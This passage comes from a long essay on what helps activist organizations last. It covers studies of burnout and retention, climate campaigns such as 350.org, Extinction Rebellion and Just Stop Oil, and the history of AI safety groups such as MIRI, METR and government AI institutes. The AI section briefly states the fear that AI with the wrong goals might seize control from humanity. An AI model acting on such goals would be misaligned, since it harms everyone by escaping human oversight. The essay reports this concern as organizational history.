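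Walker and colleagues found that memberless groups had not pushed out membership groups, but they did not test which kind lasts longer. They also note that a 1985 survey counted more than twice as many ties between people and organizations when it included people who only gave money. Many supporters evidently don't think of themselves as members, which makes it easy for them to stop giving.

The evidence is less clear on whether a local group should join a national organization. McCarthy and Zald expected a federation to be steadier than a central office with a mailing list, but their prediction concerns the whole organization, whose local parts may still be fragile. In North Carolina, the odds of closing were about 2.7 times as high for groups with a formal tie to a larger body as for independent groups, though the estimate is imprecise. Walker and McCarthy found some evidence that belonging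 to an organizing network helped, while Minkoff found no effect. Weed's 1991 study of Mothers Against Drunk Driving may help explain the conflicting results. Chapters that the central office strongly influenced closed more often than chapters that ran their own affairs. Weed thought local people knew their towns better and could adapt faster.

A chapter's closure may also matter less than an independent group's. Members of a closed Sierra Club group can join another nearby, and the national office still has their addresses. None of these studies tracked whether members did join another group.

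Two European studies asked leaders whether they feared for their organization's survival. Bolleyer and Correa (2020), in *Self-maintenance vs. goal attainment*, surveyed political parties, interest groups and service organizations in Germany, Norway, Switzerland and Britain in 2016. Leaders worried less when their organization was stable and had loyal members who took part in its work. Money seemed less central than earlier writers had thought. Heylen, Fraussen and Beyers examined competition, ties to government and internal structure, and linked a more developed division of labour to less worry. Leaders' fears are an imperfect measure of whether organizations close, since a complacent leader's organization may be in more danger than an anxious leader's. Still, these results give some support to Kim's finding that members matter more than budgets, from countries with very different politics.

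### A single goal before and after victory

The groups Gamson studied did better with one demand, and so did the Freeze Campaign in its early years. In *The pitfalls of winning*, Faupel (2010) studied what happens afterwards by comparing how far the periodicals of the National American Woman Suffrage Association and the National Woman's Party emphasized collective effort from 1910 to 1930. She concluded that an organization with a single issue reacts faster and more sharply to outside events than one with several, and so has more trouble keeping people working together over the long term.

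Two organizations are too few to establish a general rule, and what an organization prints is only an indirect measure of what its members do. But Zald and Ash predicted the same thing, and SANE's loss of income after the test ban treaty is a good example. A narrow goal probably makes it easier for an organization to win but harder to continue afterward, so the choice of goal depends on whether there will be more to do after the victory. British abolitionists got both advantages by starting a new society with a broader goal after they had won.

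### Who stays

A group can keep its office and bank account while its members drift away, so studies of which organizations survive don't show which activists stay. The best evidence on who stays comes from records that activists filled in before anyone knew who would. Doug McAdam found such records for Freedom Summer, a 1964 project that brought mostly white northern students to Mississippi to register black voters and teach. About 700 of the applicants went, and about 240 withdrew after being accepted. The two groups expressed similar commitment to civil rights on their application forms, but the students who went knew more of the other participants.

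McAdam's study covers a single dangerous summer, and knowing other volunteers may matter less in ordinary work that lasts for years. James Downton and Paul Wehr studied that kind of work in *The Persistent Activist* (1997) by interviewing peace activists in Colorado. Most had stayed active for years, and some had left. Those who stayed felt close to a particular group, had friends or relatives who approved of what they did, and had arranged their jobs and family lives to leave time for it. Like McAdam's study, this suggests that personal ties are important. However, the interviews took place after people had already stayed or left, and someone who has spent ten years in a group will naturally have friends there.

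Bert Klandermans, a Dutch social psychologist, studied people who left the Dutch movement against cruise missiles, which shrank after the government agreed in November 1985 to accept the missiles. In *The Social Psychology of Protest* (1997), he writes that people leave gradually. They get less satisfaction from taking part, and their commitment weakens until they begin to think of leaving. Then some event, which may be quite small, makes them quit. If he is right, the reason a departing activist gives may be only the last of several. An organizer who hears that a volunteer left because of a quarrel over a leaflet would have reason to ask about the previous year.

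### Burnout

Most recent research on burnout among activists comes from interviews by Paul Gorski and his colleagues. In one study they interviewed 22 American social justice and human rights activists. George Mason University's *Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among activists* (2016) reports that 77 per cent of them, or about 17 people, blamed burnout for illnesses. One had caught pneumonia twice, and some were too depressed to get out of bed. Two thought stress had caused their cancer, though interviews can't establish whether it did.

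The activists described long hours and a feeling that looking after themselves was selfish. They also described infighting and bullying by other activists, and some activists of colour said that racism inside the movement had worn them down. Gorski heard similar accounts from activists in other movements. He and his co-authors interviewed 17 animal rights activists, who attributed their burnout to their own temperament and motives, the culture of their organizations, and fights within the movement. Thirty racial justice activists also named hostility from outside the movement. The Society Pages reports, in a summary of a study of 14 education justice activists, that they felt guilty about taking time off or even mentioning burnout. Gorski and Chen called this a "culture of martyrdom".

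Urgent movements seem likely to produce such a culture, because taking a weekend off can look like a moral failure. But this is only a reasonable guess, since none of these studies measured how urgent the activists thought their cause was.

The interviews show how activists explain their own burnout, but not what causes people to leave. Gorski generally chose people who had burned out, with no comparison group of activists who had worked the same hours and been through the same quarrels without burning out. Perhaps almost everyone in these movements is overworked, and some other difference determines who burns out. A better study would ask every member of several groups about their hours, conflicts and friendships, then check two years later who was still there. Until then, overwork, infighting and a culture of sacrifice are plausible causes of leaving, but the evidence for them is activists'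 own accounts. The evidence for personal ties is somewhat better, because McAdam could measure them beforehand.

In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), academics who study movements rated internal conflict and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement's success. Their answers agree with Gamson's findings but may not be independent evidence, since some of them have presumably read Gamson.

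### Remedies

Researchers have proposed several remedies for burnout without testing them properly. Gorski and Chen recommended that activists talk openly about burnout and have somewhere to turn for support. Gorski later asked activists about mindfulness practices such as meditation, but relied on their own reports of whether these helped. Hudler (2023) interviewed nine activists in Arizona and argued in *Sustainable movements need sustained mentoring* that experienced activists should mentor newer ones. Mentoring would at least create the personal ties that seem to keep people involved. Hudler did not compare activists who had mentors with similar activists who had none.

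The nearest tests of ways to reduce burnout come from other kinds of work. A 2016 review by Colin West and colleagues found that burnout among doctors fell modestly after both workplace changes, such as shorter shifts, and individual programmes, such as stress management. Doctors and activists both tend to think that resting will make other people suffer, so the results may apply to activists too. A volunteer group cannot set shifts as a hospital does, but it can decide how many campaigns to run at once.

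The table rates the evidence for the main choices an organization can make. No rating is higher than "moderate", because researchers have been able to observe these choices but not assign them at random.

| Choice | Direction of the evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid factional splits | More success, though failure also causes splits | Moderate |
| Pursue a single goal | More success, then a harder time continuing | Moderate before victory, weak after |
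| Adopt a basic formal structure | Fewer closures, less innovation | Moderate |
| Hire paid staff | No consistent effect; may endanger small local groups | Moderate |
| Recruit more members | Fewer closures | Moderate |
| Work with local and state officials | Fewer closures in three movements | Moderate |
| Work in party election campaigns | More closures | Weak |
| Take part in lawsuits without paid staff | More closures | Weak |
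| Join a national organization | Conflicting; tight central control may hurt | Weak |
| Build friendships among members | More people stay | Weak to moderate |
| Limit workloads and offer mentoring | Activists expect it to help | Untested among activists |

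## Climate campaigns, 2006 to 2026

Groups that deal regularly with officials seem to survive better than others, but access does not guarantee that a law will pass. America's largest environmental groups had excellent access in 2009, but the climate bill they had spent years preparing failed.

### The bill that failed in 2010

Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) helped make global warming a major public concern. The next year, the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups joined large companies such as the electricity producer Duke Energy to launch the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). They wanted a "cap-and-trade" law, under which the government sets a limit on total carbon emissions that falls over time, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies trade them.

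*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) recounts how USCAP published a detailed plan in January 2009 and the House of Representatives passed a bill that June by 219 votes to 212. In the Senate, the bill needed 60 votes to get past a filibuster. No Republican would support it, Democrats from coal and oil states were reluctant, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up.

Skocpol compares this with the campaign for President Obama's health insurance law, passed in March 2010. Health reformers also bargained with industry, but they had local support from Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions and community groups. HCAN had about $47 million over two years, $27 million of it from one foundation. Each group on its steering committee had to assign two staff members and contribute at least $500,000 in money and other resources. HCAN organized across the country and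 lobbied friendly members of Congress as well as doubtful ones. When the Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in January 2010, its local groups kept pressing Congress to pass a bill, even after HCAN had given up its favourite demand, a public insurance plan.

The climate campaigners had more money but spent most of it on advertising and experts. Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection received $80–100 million a year. Clean Energy Works spent about $50 million on advertisements and sent some 200 organizers into 28 states, but only after the House had voted on the cap-and-trade bill. The advertisements promised jobs and security without explaining the bill. In May 2009 only 24 per cent of Americans in one poll said they understood the term "cap and trade". Opponents told families the bill would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

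The partnership with business also weakened the environmental groups' position. A company could help write the bill and still belong to a trade association that lobbied against it. The groups couldn't campaign for anything stronger than the deal they had signed, so they kept making concessions.

Eric Pooley, a journalist who had since joined the Environmental Defense Fund, disputed this account in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He argued that campaigners had always wanted outside pressure too, and had sought allies among unions, churches and veterans, but the alliances proved weak. He said the opportunity created by the 2008 election was too short to build a grassroots movement. Joe Romm, also writing in Grist, gave environmental groups only a small part of the blame and Obama more. David Roberts agreed with most of Skocpol's diagnosis in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about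 the cap and trade fight*. But he thought the bill would have passed without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at another time, and that everyone would then have praised USCAP's strategy.

The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 per cent, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. If that is roughly right, several things could have changed the result, and nobody can single out the lack of local groups as the cause. Democrats could also unite more easily behind health reform, and the Senate insiders Skocpol interviewed dismissed HCAN's contribution. Probably no amount of organizing would have won 60 votes for a carbon cap in 2010. Pooley's point about time still supports Skocpol's advice, because a movement that cannot build local groups during a brief opportunity has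 to build them beforehand.

Bill McKibben, the founder of the climate group 350.org, argued in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that partial reforms help in health care, but that climate change is a "time-limited" problem and small steps no longer do much good after long delay. For any urgent movement, a weak law may use up the political will for a strong one, or it may give later governments something to strengthen.

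### Six designs

After 2010 many activists gave up on bargaining among insiders and tried to build mass movements or small groups willing to break the law. The table compares six of these movements and groups. The Climate Emergency Fund, which appears twice in the table, is an American charity founded in 2019 to pay for disruptive protest.

| Campaign and starting year | Who set strategy | Main money | Scale at its height |
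|---|---|---|---|
| 350.org, 2008 | Board and staff | Individuals and foundations | More than 7,000 events on one day in 2010 |
| Sunrise Movement, 2017 | Founders' written plan, then national staff | Foundations and individuals | More than 400 local hubs, about 2020 |
| Extinction Rebellion, 2018 | Many small groups, each running its own work | Crowdfunding and a few rich donors | Tens of thousands in London, April 2023 |
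| Fridays for Future, 2018 | Local and national groups of students | Small donations | Several million strikers, September 2019 |
| Just Stop Oil, 2022 | A small strategy group | Climate Emergency Fund, later small donations | About 3,300 arrests in three years |
| Last Generation, 2022 | A core team | Climate Emergency Fund and other donations | Hundreds of people blocking roads |

### 350.org

McKibben and students from Middlebury College in Vermont named 350.org after 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a level that some scientists considered the safe limit and that the atmosphere had already passed. The organization became known for opposing the Keystone XL oil pipeline and for persuading universities and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies.

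Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows how little it had in reserve. Revenue fell from $19.7 million in the 2024 financial year to $16.9 million in 2025, while spending was $21.9 million. It had also run a deficit in 2024. Its net assets halved to $4.7 million, and donors had restricted the use of more than half of that. The remaining $1.8 million would have covered about a month's spending.

In November 2025, 350.org's executive director announced in *Time for Change* (Jellema 2025) that the organization would cut its staff by about 30 per cent. It also suspended its programmes in the United States and some other countries and kept only three American staff, according to E&E News' *Green group 350.org suspends US operations*. Jellema reported a 25 per cent fall in income for the 2025 and 2026 financial years. The Trump administration's threats against environmental groups and their funders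 would have hurt even the most careful organization, but two years of deficits had left 350.org with very little time to adjust.

Many local groups that use 350.org's name did not depend on its money. In *Response to 350.org Suspending U.S. Operations* (2025), 350 Seattle expressed shock at the decision and said it was legally and financially independent. Bell (2025), in *350 Mass' Work for Climate Justice Will Continue*, described the Massachusetts group as one of 16 large independent affiliates that plan together through their own council. As in the nuclear freeze, local groups kept going after the national office faltered, and the national office had no claim on their funds. The international organization is still campaigning in late 2026, with a smaller staff.

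### The Sunrise Movement

About a dozen young Americans, several of them from fossil fuel divestment campaigns, founded the Sunrise Movement. They had trained with Momentum, an organization that teaches a method called front-loading, in which founders spend months writing down a movement's story, aims, strategy and rules before it launches. Anyone who accepts these can then start a local group, or "hub", without asking permission.

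The method worked very well at first. In November 2018, Sunrise members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House, and demanded a "Green New Deal" of public investment in clean energy and jobs. Newspapers covered the protest, hundreds of new hubs formed, and most Democratic presidential candidates endorsed the idea.

Sunrise's founders had planned mainly for the period up to the 2020 election. They gave hubs guidance on how to grow but little formal say over national decisions, and after the election the hubs no longer had an agreed next step. Many hubs had already stopped meeting during the pandemic. Members argued with the national staff about race and who held power, and in 2021 the Washington hub caused a public dispute by refusing to join a rally with Jewish groups that supported Israel. Sunrise restructured in 2022 and survived with many fewer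 hubs. In late 2025 it broadened its aims to include resisting authoritarian government under Trump.

Front-loading lets strangers act together quickly, but it does not settle how they should change the plan when circumstances change. A constitution with elections and voting rules does that fairly well.

### Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion began in London in October 2018 with demands that the government tell the truth about the climate, cut net emissions to zero by 2025 and set up a citizens' assembly. Its founders drew on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who had found that campaigns against governments rarely failed once 3.5 per cent of the population took part, which in Britain would have meant more than two million people. Most of those campaigns aimed to bring down a regime or end an occupation, so the figure may not apply to campaigns to change policy in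 a democracy.

In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion supporters blocked several places in central London for over a week, and police arrested more than a thousand of them. British newspapers mentioned the group over 4,000 times that month, according to *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026).

Anyone who accepted Extinction Rebellion's ten principles could act in its name, and small groups made their own decisions about the tasks they took on. This let the movement grow fast, but nobody could stop a group from acting on a bad idea. In October 2019 a few activists climbed onto Underground trains at rush hour, although most members who had answered an internal poll opposed the action. Angry commuters dragged one man off a roof. Footage of the incident harmed the whole movement, including the members who had voted against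 the action.

The pandemic then made mass protest impossible for long periods. Some of the more radical members, including the co-founder Roger Hallam, left to start smaller, more disruptive groups. On 1 January 2023 those who remained announced, under the heading "We Quit", that they would stop using public disruption as their main tactic. That April they held the Big One, a legal four-day gathering outside Parliament. Berglund and colleagues estimate that it drew between a hundred and a thousand times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, yet Just Stop Oil got more newspaper coverage that month.

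The government did not meet the marchers' demands. Extinction Rebellion still has local groups but has received much less attention since 2021. Rupert Read, a former spokesman, and Caroline Lucas, a former Green member of Parliament, have tried to organize people who want to act without breaking the law. Prospect found that their appeal did not ask people to do anything as clear as blocking a road.

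### Fridays for Future

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then fifteen, sat down outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. Students elsewhere copied her, and organizers counted several million people at strikes around the world in one week of September 2019. In Germany they counted 1.4 million on one day, about 1.7 per cent of the population.

A school strike needs no money or office, and students already meet every day, so schools brought supporters together much as churches had for the nuclear freeze. In Germany, local Fridays for Future groups sent delegates to regular conference calls to settle national plans. The pandemic closed the schools, and many of the first organizers had left by the time classes resumed. In October 2023 the international group's social media accounts posted attacks on Israel, and the German branch publicly disowned the posts. Fridays for Future still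 holds strikes, but in September 2024 the German organizers counted only about 75,000 people.

### Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

Hallam and other former members of Extinction Rebellion concluded that a few dozen people willing to go to prison could get more attention than a large march. Just Stop Oil's supporters blocked motorways, interrupted sports events and threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh painting. They demanded that the British government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. According to Novara Media's *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?*, activists had meant this demand to be a quick win that would give the climate movement confidence.

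Labour promised to end new oil and gas licences and won the 2024 election. In March 2025 Just Stop Oil, whose supporters had by then gone to prison 180 times, announced that it would stop. In its closing statement, printed in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025), the group claimed that its demand was "now government policy". *Just Stop Oil Has Called It Quits* (Mortimer, 2025) reports a less triumphant explanation from Mel Carrington, a spokesperson. She said that the strategy group had considered the finances, the press coverage and "the energy in the system", and had concluded that the campaign was no longer achieving what was needed. She also mentioned fatigue.

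The sociologist Graeme Hayes was not surprised. He said in *What next for climate activism*, a Guardian article republished by e-mc2.gr, that groups of this kind do not last because members exhaust themselves in constant conflict with the public and the state. Some activists have since turned to secret sabotage, and others have attempted citizens' arrests of company directors. Like the Emergency Peace Campaign, Just Stop Oil was short-lived and had few volunteers, but its supporters suffered far worse consequences for taking part.

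Germany's Last Generation had a similar history. Its members glued their hands to roads to demand measures such as a motorway speed limit. In 2023 police raided members' homes on suspicion of forming a criminal organization. The group gave up gluing in early 2024 and won 0.3 per cent of the German vote in that year's European election. In 2025 it renamed itself New Generation, while some members set up a separate organization. A study described in Climate Matters' *Study of the month* found that German newspapers usually reported on Fridays for Future's demands but wrote about Last Generation mainly in terms of extremism and crime.

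### Do radicals help moderates?

Supporters of disruptive groups often reply to criticism by citing the radical flank effect. They concede that the public dislikes the radicals but argue that moderate groups gain from the comparison.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical group can raise support for a moderate one, using two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about an activist group, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group averaged 73 on a 100-point scale when the first group had used radical tactics, and 69 when it had not. In the animal rights experiment, radical aims alone had little effect. The researchers acknowledge that reading the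 two descriptions in sequence may have encouraged people to contrast them.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues polled the British public before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for such protests, so it has an interest in this result. Berglund and colleagues, who do not fund them, call the effect very small. Polling before and after the blockade also cannot rule out other causes, such as the United Nations climate conference that was in the news that month.

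*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports the largest experiment, in which 8,001 French people read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the less they supported the group, the less willing they were to join the climate movement, and the less they favoured measures such as a carbon tax. Extreme action did not raise support for a moderate group. Smaller experiments have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, which covers studies of 485 and 455 people, a radical wing raised support for moderates in one study and lowered support for the radicals in the other. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British people, in which extreme tactics hurt the activists but not the wider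 movement. A 2025 review summarized by Climate Matters found effects in both directions and suggested that harm to moderates is more likely when radicals use violence.

Surveys also suggest that Just Stop Oil had no dramatic effect on support for its own cause. Only 16 per cent of the British public viewed the group favourably. Of 250 people whom Berglund and colleagues questioned in July 2023, 83 per cent had heard of it, but only 17 could describe its demand reasonably well. The number of articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. Just Stop Oil may have contributed to this rise, but the government also announced new licences at the end of July, which would have drawn coverage anyway. Concern about climate change barely changed. Support for a ban on licences fell that summer, mainly among Conservative voters, but had recovered by February 2025.

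These studies are weak evidence about whether an organization will last, because most of them measured opinions minutes after people had read a description. Sam Nadel, whose research group worked on the M25 study, says in the Guardian article that people exposed to the protests were also more likely to volunteer or donate. But nobody has checked whether Friends of the Earth had more members or a larger income several years later. A three-point rise in approval does little for an organization unless somebody turns it into subscriptions. Jenkins and Eckert's finding that funders supported moderate civil rights groups during the unrest of the 1960s is more relevant because it concerns money.

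The experiments also did not measure effects on the law. In 2022 and 2023 Parliament gave the police wider powers over protests and created new offences, partly in response to Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. In a 2023 survey by Berglund and colleagues, only 29 per cent of people favoured prison for non-violent disruptive protest in general, but in a poll the next year, a majority approved of the long sentences for Just Stop Oil's members. The new laws also apply to moderate protesters, and will still apply long after Just Stop Oil has gone.

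### "Twelve years"

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the United Nations, published a report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. In scenarios that met this target with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. Journalists subtracted 2018 from 2030 and wrote that the world had 12 years to prevent a catastrophe.

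The scientists had described 2030 as a milestone on the way to a target that governments had chosen, and had found no natural threshold that the world would cross that year. These qualifications soon disappeared from placards and speeches. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people feared "the world is going to end in 12 years" without action, and opponents quoted the remark for years. Myles Allen, who helped write the report, asked protesters that spring to stop suggesting that disaster would arrive in 2030. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues argued the same year that deadlines could make scientists seem to have raised a false alarm.

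Several climate campaigns set deadlines. In August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, began a 100-month countdown, after which it said the world would be unlikely to avoid runaway warming. The countdown ended in December 2016 with little public notice. Extinction Rebellion's deadline for net zero passed at the end of 2025. Last Generation's name also implied a deadline, since it referred to the last generation able to prevent irreversible damage.

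The 2030 milestone is about three years away, and the world will almost certainly miss it, because fossil fuel emissions reached a new record in 2025. The average temperature from 2023 to 2025 was more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, according to the *2025 Annual Report*. Scientists judge the 1.5°C target by a longer average, so the world has not yet formally missed it. In October 2025, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres said the world would miss it within a few years.

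The climate movement has not had a moment like the Millerites' disappointment. Warming is gradual and measurable, and has continued roughly as scientists forecast, so a missed milestone does not refute the science. Public concern about the climate has stayed high in Britain. Deadline slogans may do more harm by persuading people that action after the date is useless, even though each further tenth of a degree of warming makes the damage worse. In a 2021 survey by Caroline Hickman and colleagues of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 56 per cent agreed that humanity is doomed. The survey did not measure how much slogans contributed to this belief, but the belief is a concern for a movement that needs people to work for decades.

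### What lasted, and who caused it

Britain had a climate law before any of these mass campaigns began there. In 2005 Friends of the Earth started the Big Ask, a campaign for a bill committing the government to yearly cuts in emissions. Its local groups lobbied their members of Parliament, and 412 of the 646 signed a motion in support. The Conservatives, then in opposition, competed with the Labour government to look greener. The Climate Change Act passed its final vote in the House of Commons in October 2008 by 463 to 3. Friends of the Earth had a specific bill and local people asking for it, the combination Skocpol thought the Americans lacked. It also had an easier task, because a British government with a majority does not need 60 votes out of 100.

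Under the Act, ministers must set five-year legal limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, about twelve years in advance. An independent Climate Change Committee, with its own expert staff, recommends the limits and reports to Parliament each year on progress. The government must reply, so the subject returns to Parliament even when no one is protesting. The committee cannot force ministers to act, but courts can review their plans. Friends of the Earth, the legal charity ClientEarth and another group challenged the government's climate strategy, and the High Court ruled it unlawful in 2022. The groups won again in 2024.

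In 2019 Parliament raised the Climate Change Act's target for 2050 from an 80 per cent cut in emissions to net zero. Ministers had asked the Committee on Climate Change for advice on a tougher target in mid-October 2018, two weeks before Extinction Rebellion launched, so the group's protests cannot have prompted the request. The new target came two months after its London protests, which may have made it easier for the government to accept the advice quickly.

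The German strikers have a better claim. The government announced its main climate package on the day of the 1.4 million strike, but the law that followed was weaker than the strikers wanted. Luisa Neubauer, their best-known organizer, then joined a group of mostly young people who challenged it in the constitutional court. In 2021 the court ruled that the law left too much of the burden until after 2030, and the government tightened its targets within months. This is an answer to McKibben's worry about half measures, at least where courts will enforce them.

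In 2022 Congress approved several hundred billion dollars in subsidies for clean energy, a major win for American campaigners. The Sunrise Movement had helped make climate a priority for Democrats, but the law's final terms came from private bargaining with Joe Manchin, a senator from a coal state. The bill passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 with no Republican support, and in July 2025 a Republican Congress repealed many of the subsidies. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 has lasted much longer, but it no longer has near-unanimous support. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won power.

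Just Stop Oil's victory is harder to assess. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position on licences without the campaign. In November 2025 the Labour government confirmed that it would not license exploration of new fields, but it allowed some drilling next to existing ones.

Much of the progress against emissions had little to do with protest. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, largely because German subsidies created a market and Chinese factories learned to make them cheaply. Renewable energy overtook coal as the world's largest source of electricity in 2025. Activists deserve some of the credit, mostly those who pressed for the German subsidies before they became law in 2000 rather than those who marched in 2019.

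The oldest institution in the field is the United Nations climate treaty of 1992. The Paris Agreement of 2015 builds on it and requires countries to submit new national plans every five years, but nobody can make them keep their promises. The process has survived the failure of the Copenhagen talks in 2009 and two American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement. The Trump administration has announced that it will leave the 1992 treaty as well. In 2019, law students from the Pacific islands began a campaign that led the International Court of Justice to rule in July 2025 that states have a legal duty to protect the climate. That November, almost 90 countries at the treaty's annual conference in Brazil backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. 350.org called this the biggest breakthrough yet, but the conference's adopted text did not mention fossil fuels.

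## AI safety institutes, funders and companies, 2000 to 2026

People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI cannot check their forecasts against a long record, as climate scientists can with temperatures, because the event they fear has never happened. They expect companies to build systems more capable than people in almost every field, and they think nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. A system with the wrong goals might take control from humanity or kill everyone. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the 50 per cent date was 2060. The median respondent in 2023 put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 5 per cent. AI has advanced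 very quickly since then, and many people who work on AI safety now plan for such systems to arrive within a few years, though some still expect them to take decades.

The table compares seven organizations that people with this fear founded, or that governments set up partly in response to it.

| Organization and starting year | Who can change its mission | Who pays | What would probably remain if alarm faded |
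|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2000 | Its own board | Private donors | A small staff and its writings |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 | Oxford University, which closed it in 2024 | Foundations and rich donors | Former staff and the groups they started |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Its foundation's board, within terms agreed with two attorneys general | Customers and investors | The company, and perhaps its safety committee |
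| Anthropic, 2021 | Founders, trustees and shareholders, in various combinations | Customers and investors | The company and its trust |
| METR, 2022 | Its own board | Private donors | Methods of testing that engineers also find useful |
| British AI Security Institute, 2023 | Government ministers | Taxpayers | Security testing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2023 | The commerce secretary or Congress | Taxpayers | Technical standards |

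### Two research institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. He soon concluded that such AI would be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to control it. For most of the next two decades, the institute studied the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions and keep its goals. In 2020 its leaders reported that their main line of research had largely failed. In January 2024 they announced that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time and that they would focus on persuading governments and the public to stop development of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. That November the institute's researchers published a draft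 international agreement to hold off such AI until someone can build it safely.

MIRI changed nearly everything it did but kept its aim, so this was not goal displacement. An institute run mainly to survive would, if anything, have kept publishing mathematics. MIRI could change course so sharply because it had a small board, no members to consult, and savings. Large gifts of cryptocurrency in 2021 helped it go six years without a public fundraiser, until it asked for $6 million at the end of 2025. But its readers and donors deal mainly with a central office, as the donors to Einstein's Emergency Committee did, and it leaves local chapters to groups such as PauseAI.

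The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to bring the risk from AI to public attention. The institute had plenty of money, including more than £13 million from the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2018. But it was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, which in 2020 stopped it from raising funds or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

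Anders Sandberg, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute for most of its existence, blamed the faculty's bureaucracy in the institute's final report, but conceded that the institute had put too little effort into university politics and its relations with the rest of the faculty. A public scandal in January 2023 over a racist email that Bostrom had written in the 1990s probably made matters worse, but the hiring freeze had begun more than two years earlier. Belonging to a nine-century-old university gave the institute prestige but did not guarantee its survival. Researchers on AI policy had left in 2021 to make their group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent nonprofit. It is still open, having outlasted its parent organization as the American Missionary Association's colleges did.

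### Testing by nonprofits and governments

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests whether AI systems could do dangerous things, such as carrying out long projects without human help. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, began this testing in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who had also been a researcher at OpenAI. METR became independent in 2023. It does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from wealthy donors, committed about $17 million to METR.

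METR is best known for measuring how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete. Engineers and investors who don't fear a catastrophe also want to know this, so METR could probably find support if that fear faded. The most likely new source of money would be the AI companies, which would make METR less independent. It already depends on them, since it can test only what they agree to show it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that OpenAI's main safety framework provides for outside testing. In a separate framework, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

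Britain's government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The American government announced its own AI Safety Institute that month, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both institutes hired specialists and arranged to test companies' models before release. In February 2025 British ministers renamed theirs the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard against foreign rules that burden American companies.

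The new names probably helped both institutes survive. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and an office with "safety" in its name was an obvious next target. The renamed centre kept much of the same technical work, since it already studied cyberattacks and biological weapons. But unlike Britain's Climate Change Committee, neither institute was created by statute, so ministers could change its remit by announcement. An AI institute whose remit depends on ministers is more exposed to elections than a private group, though less exposed to a loss of donations.

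### OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they feared what would happen if Google alone controlled advanced AI. They announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. That was far too little to pay for the computing power it wanted. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, and capped what investors could earn.

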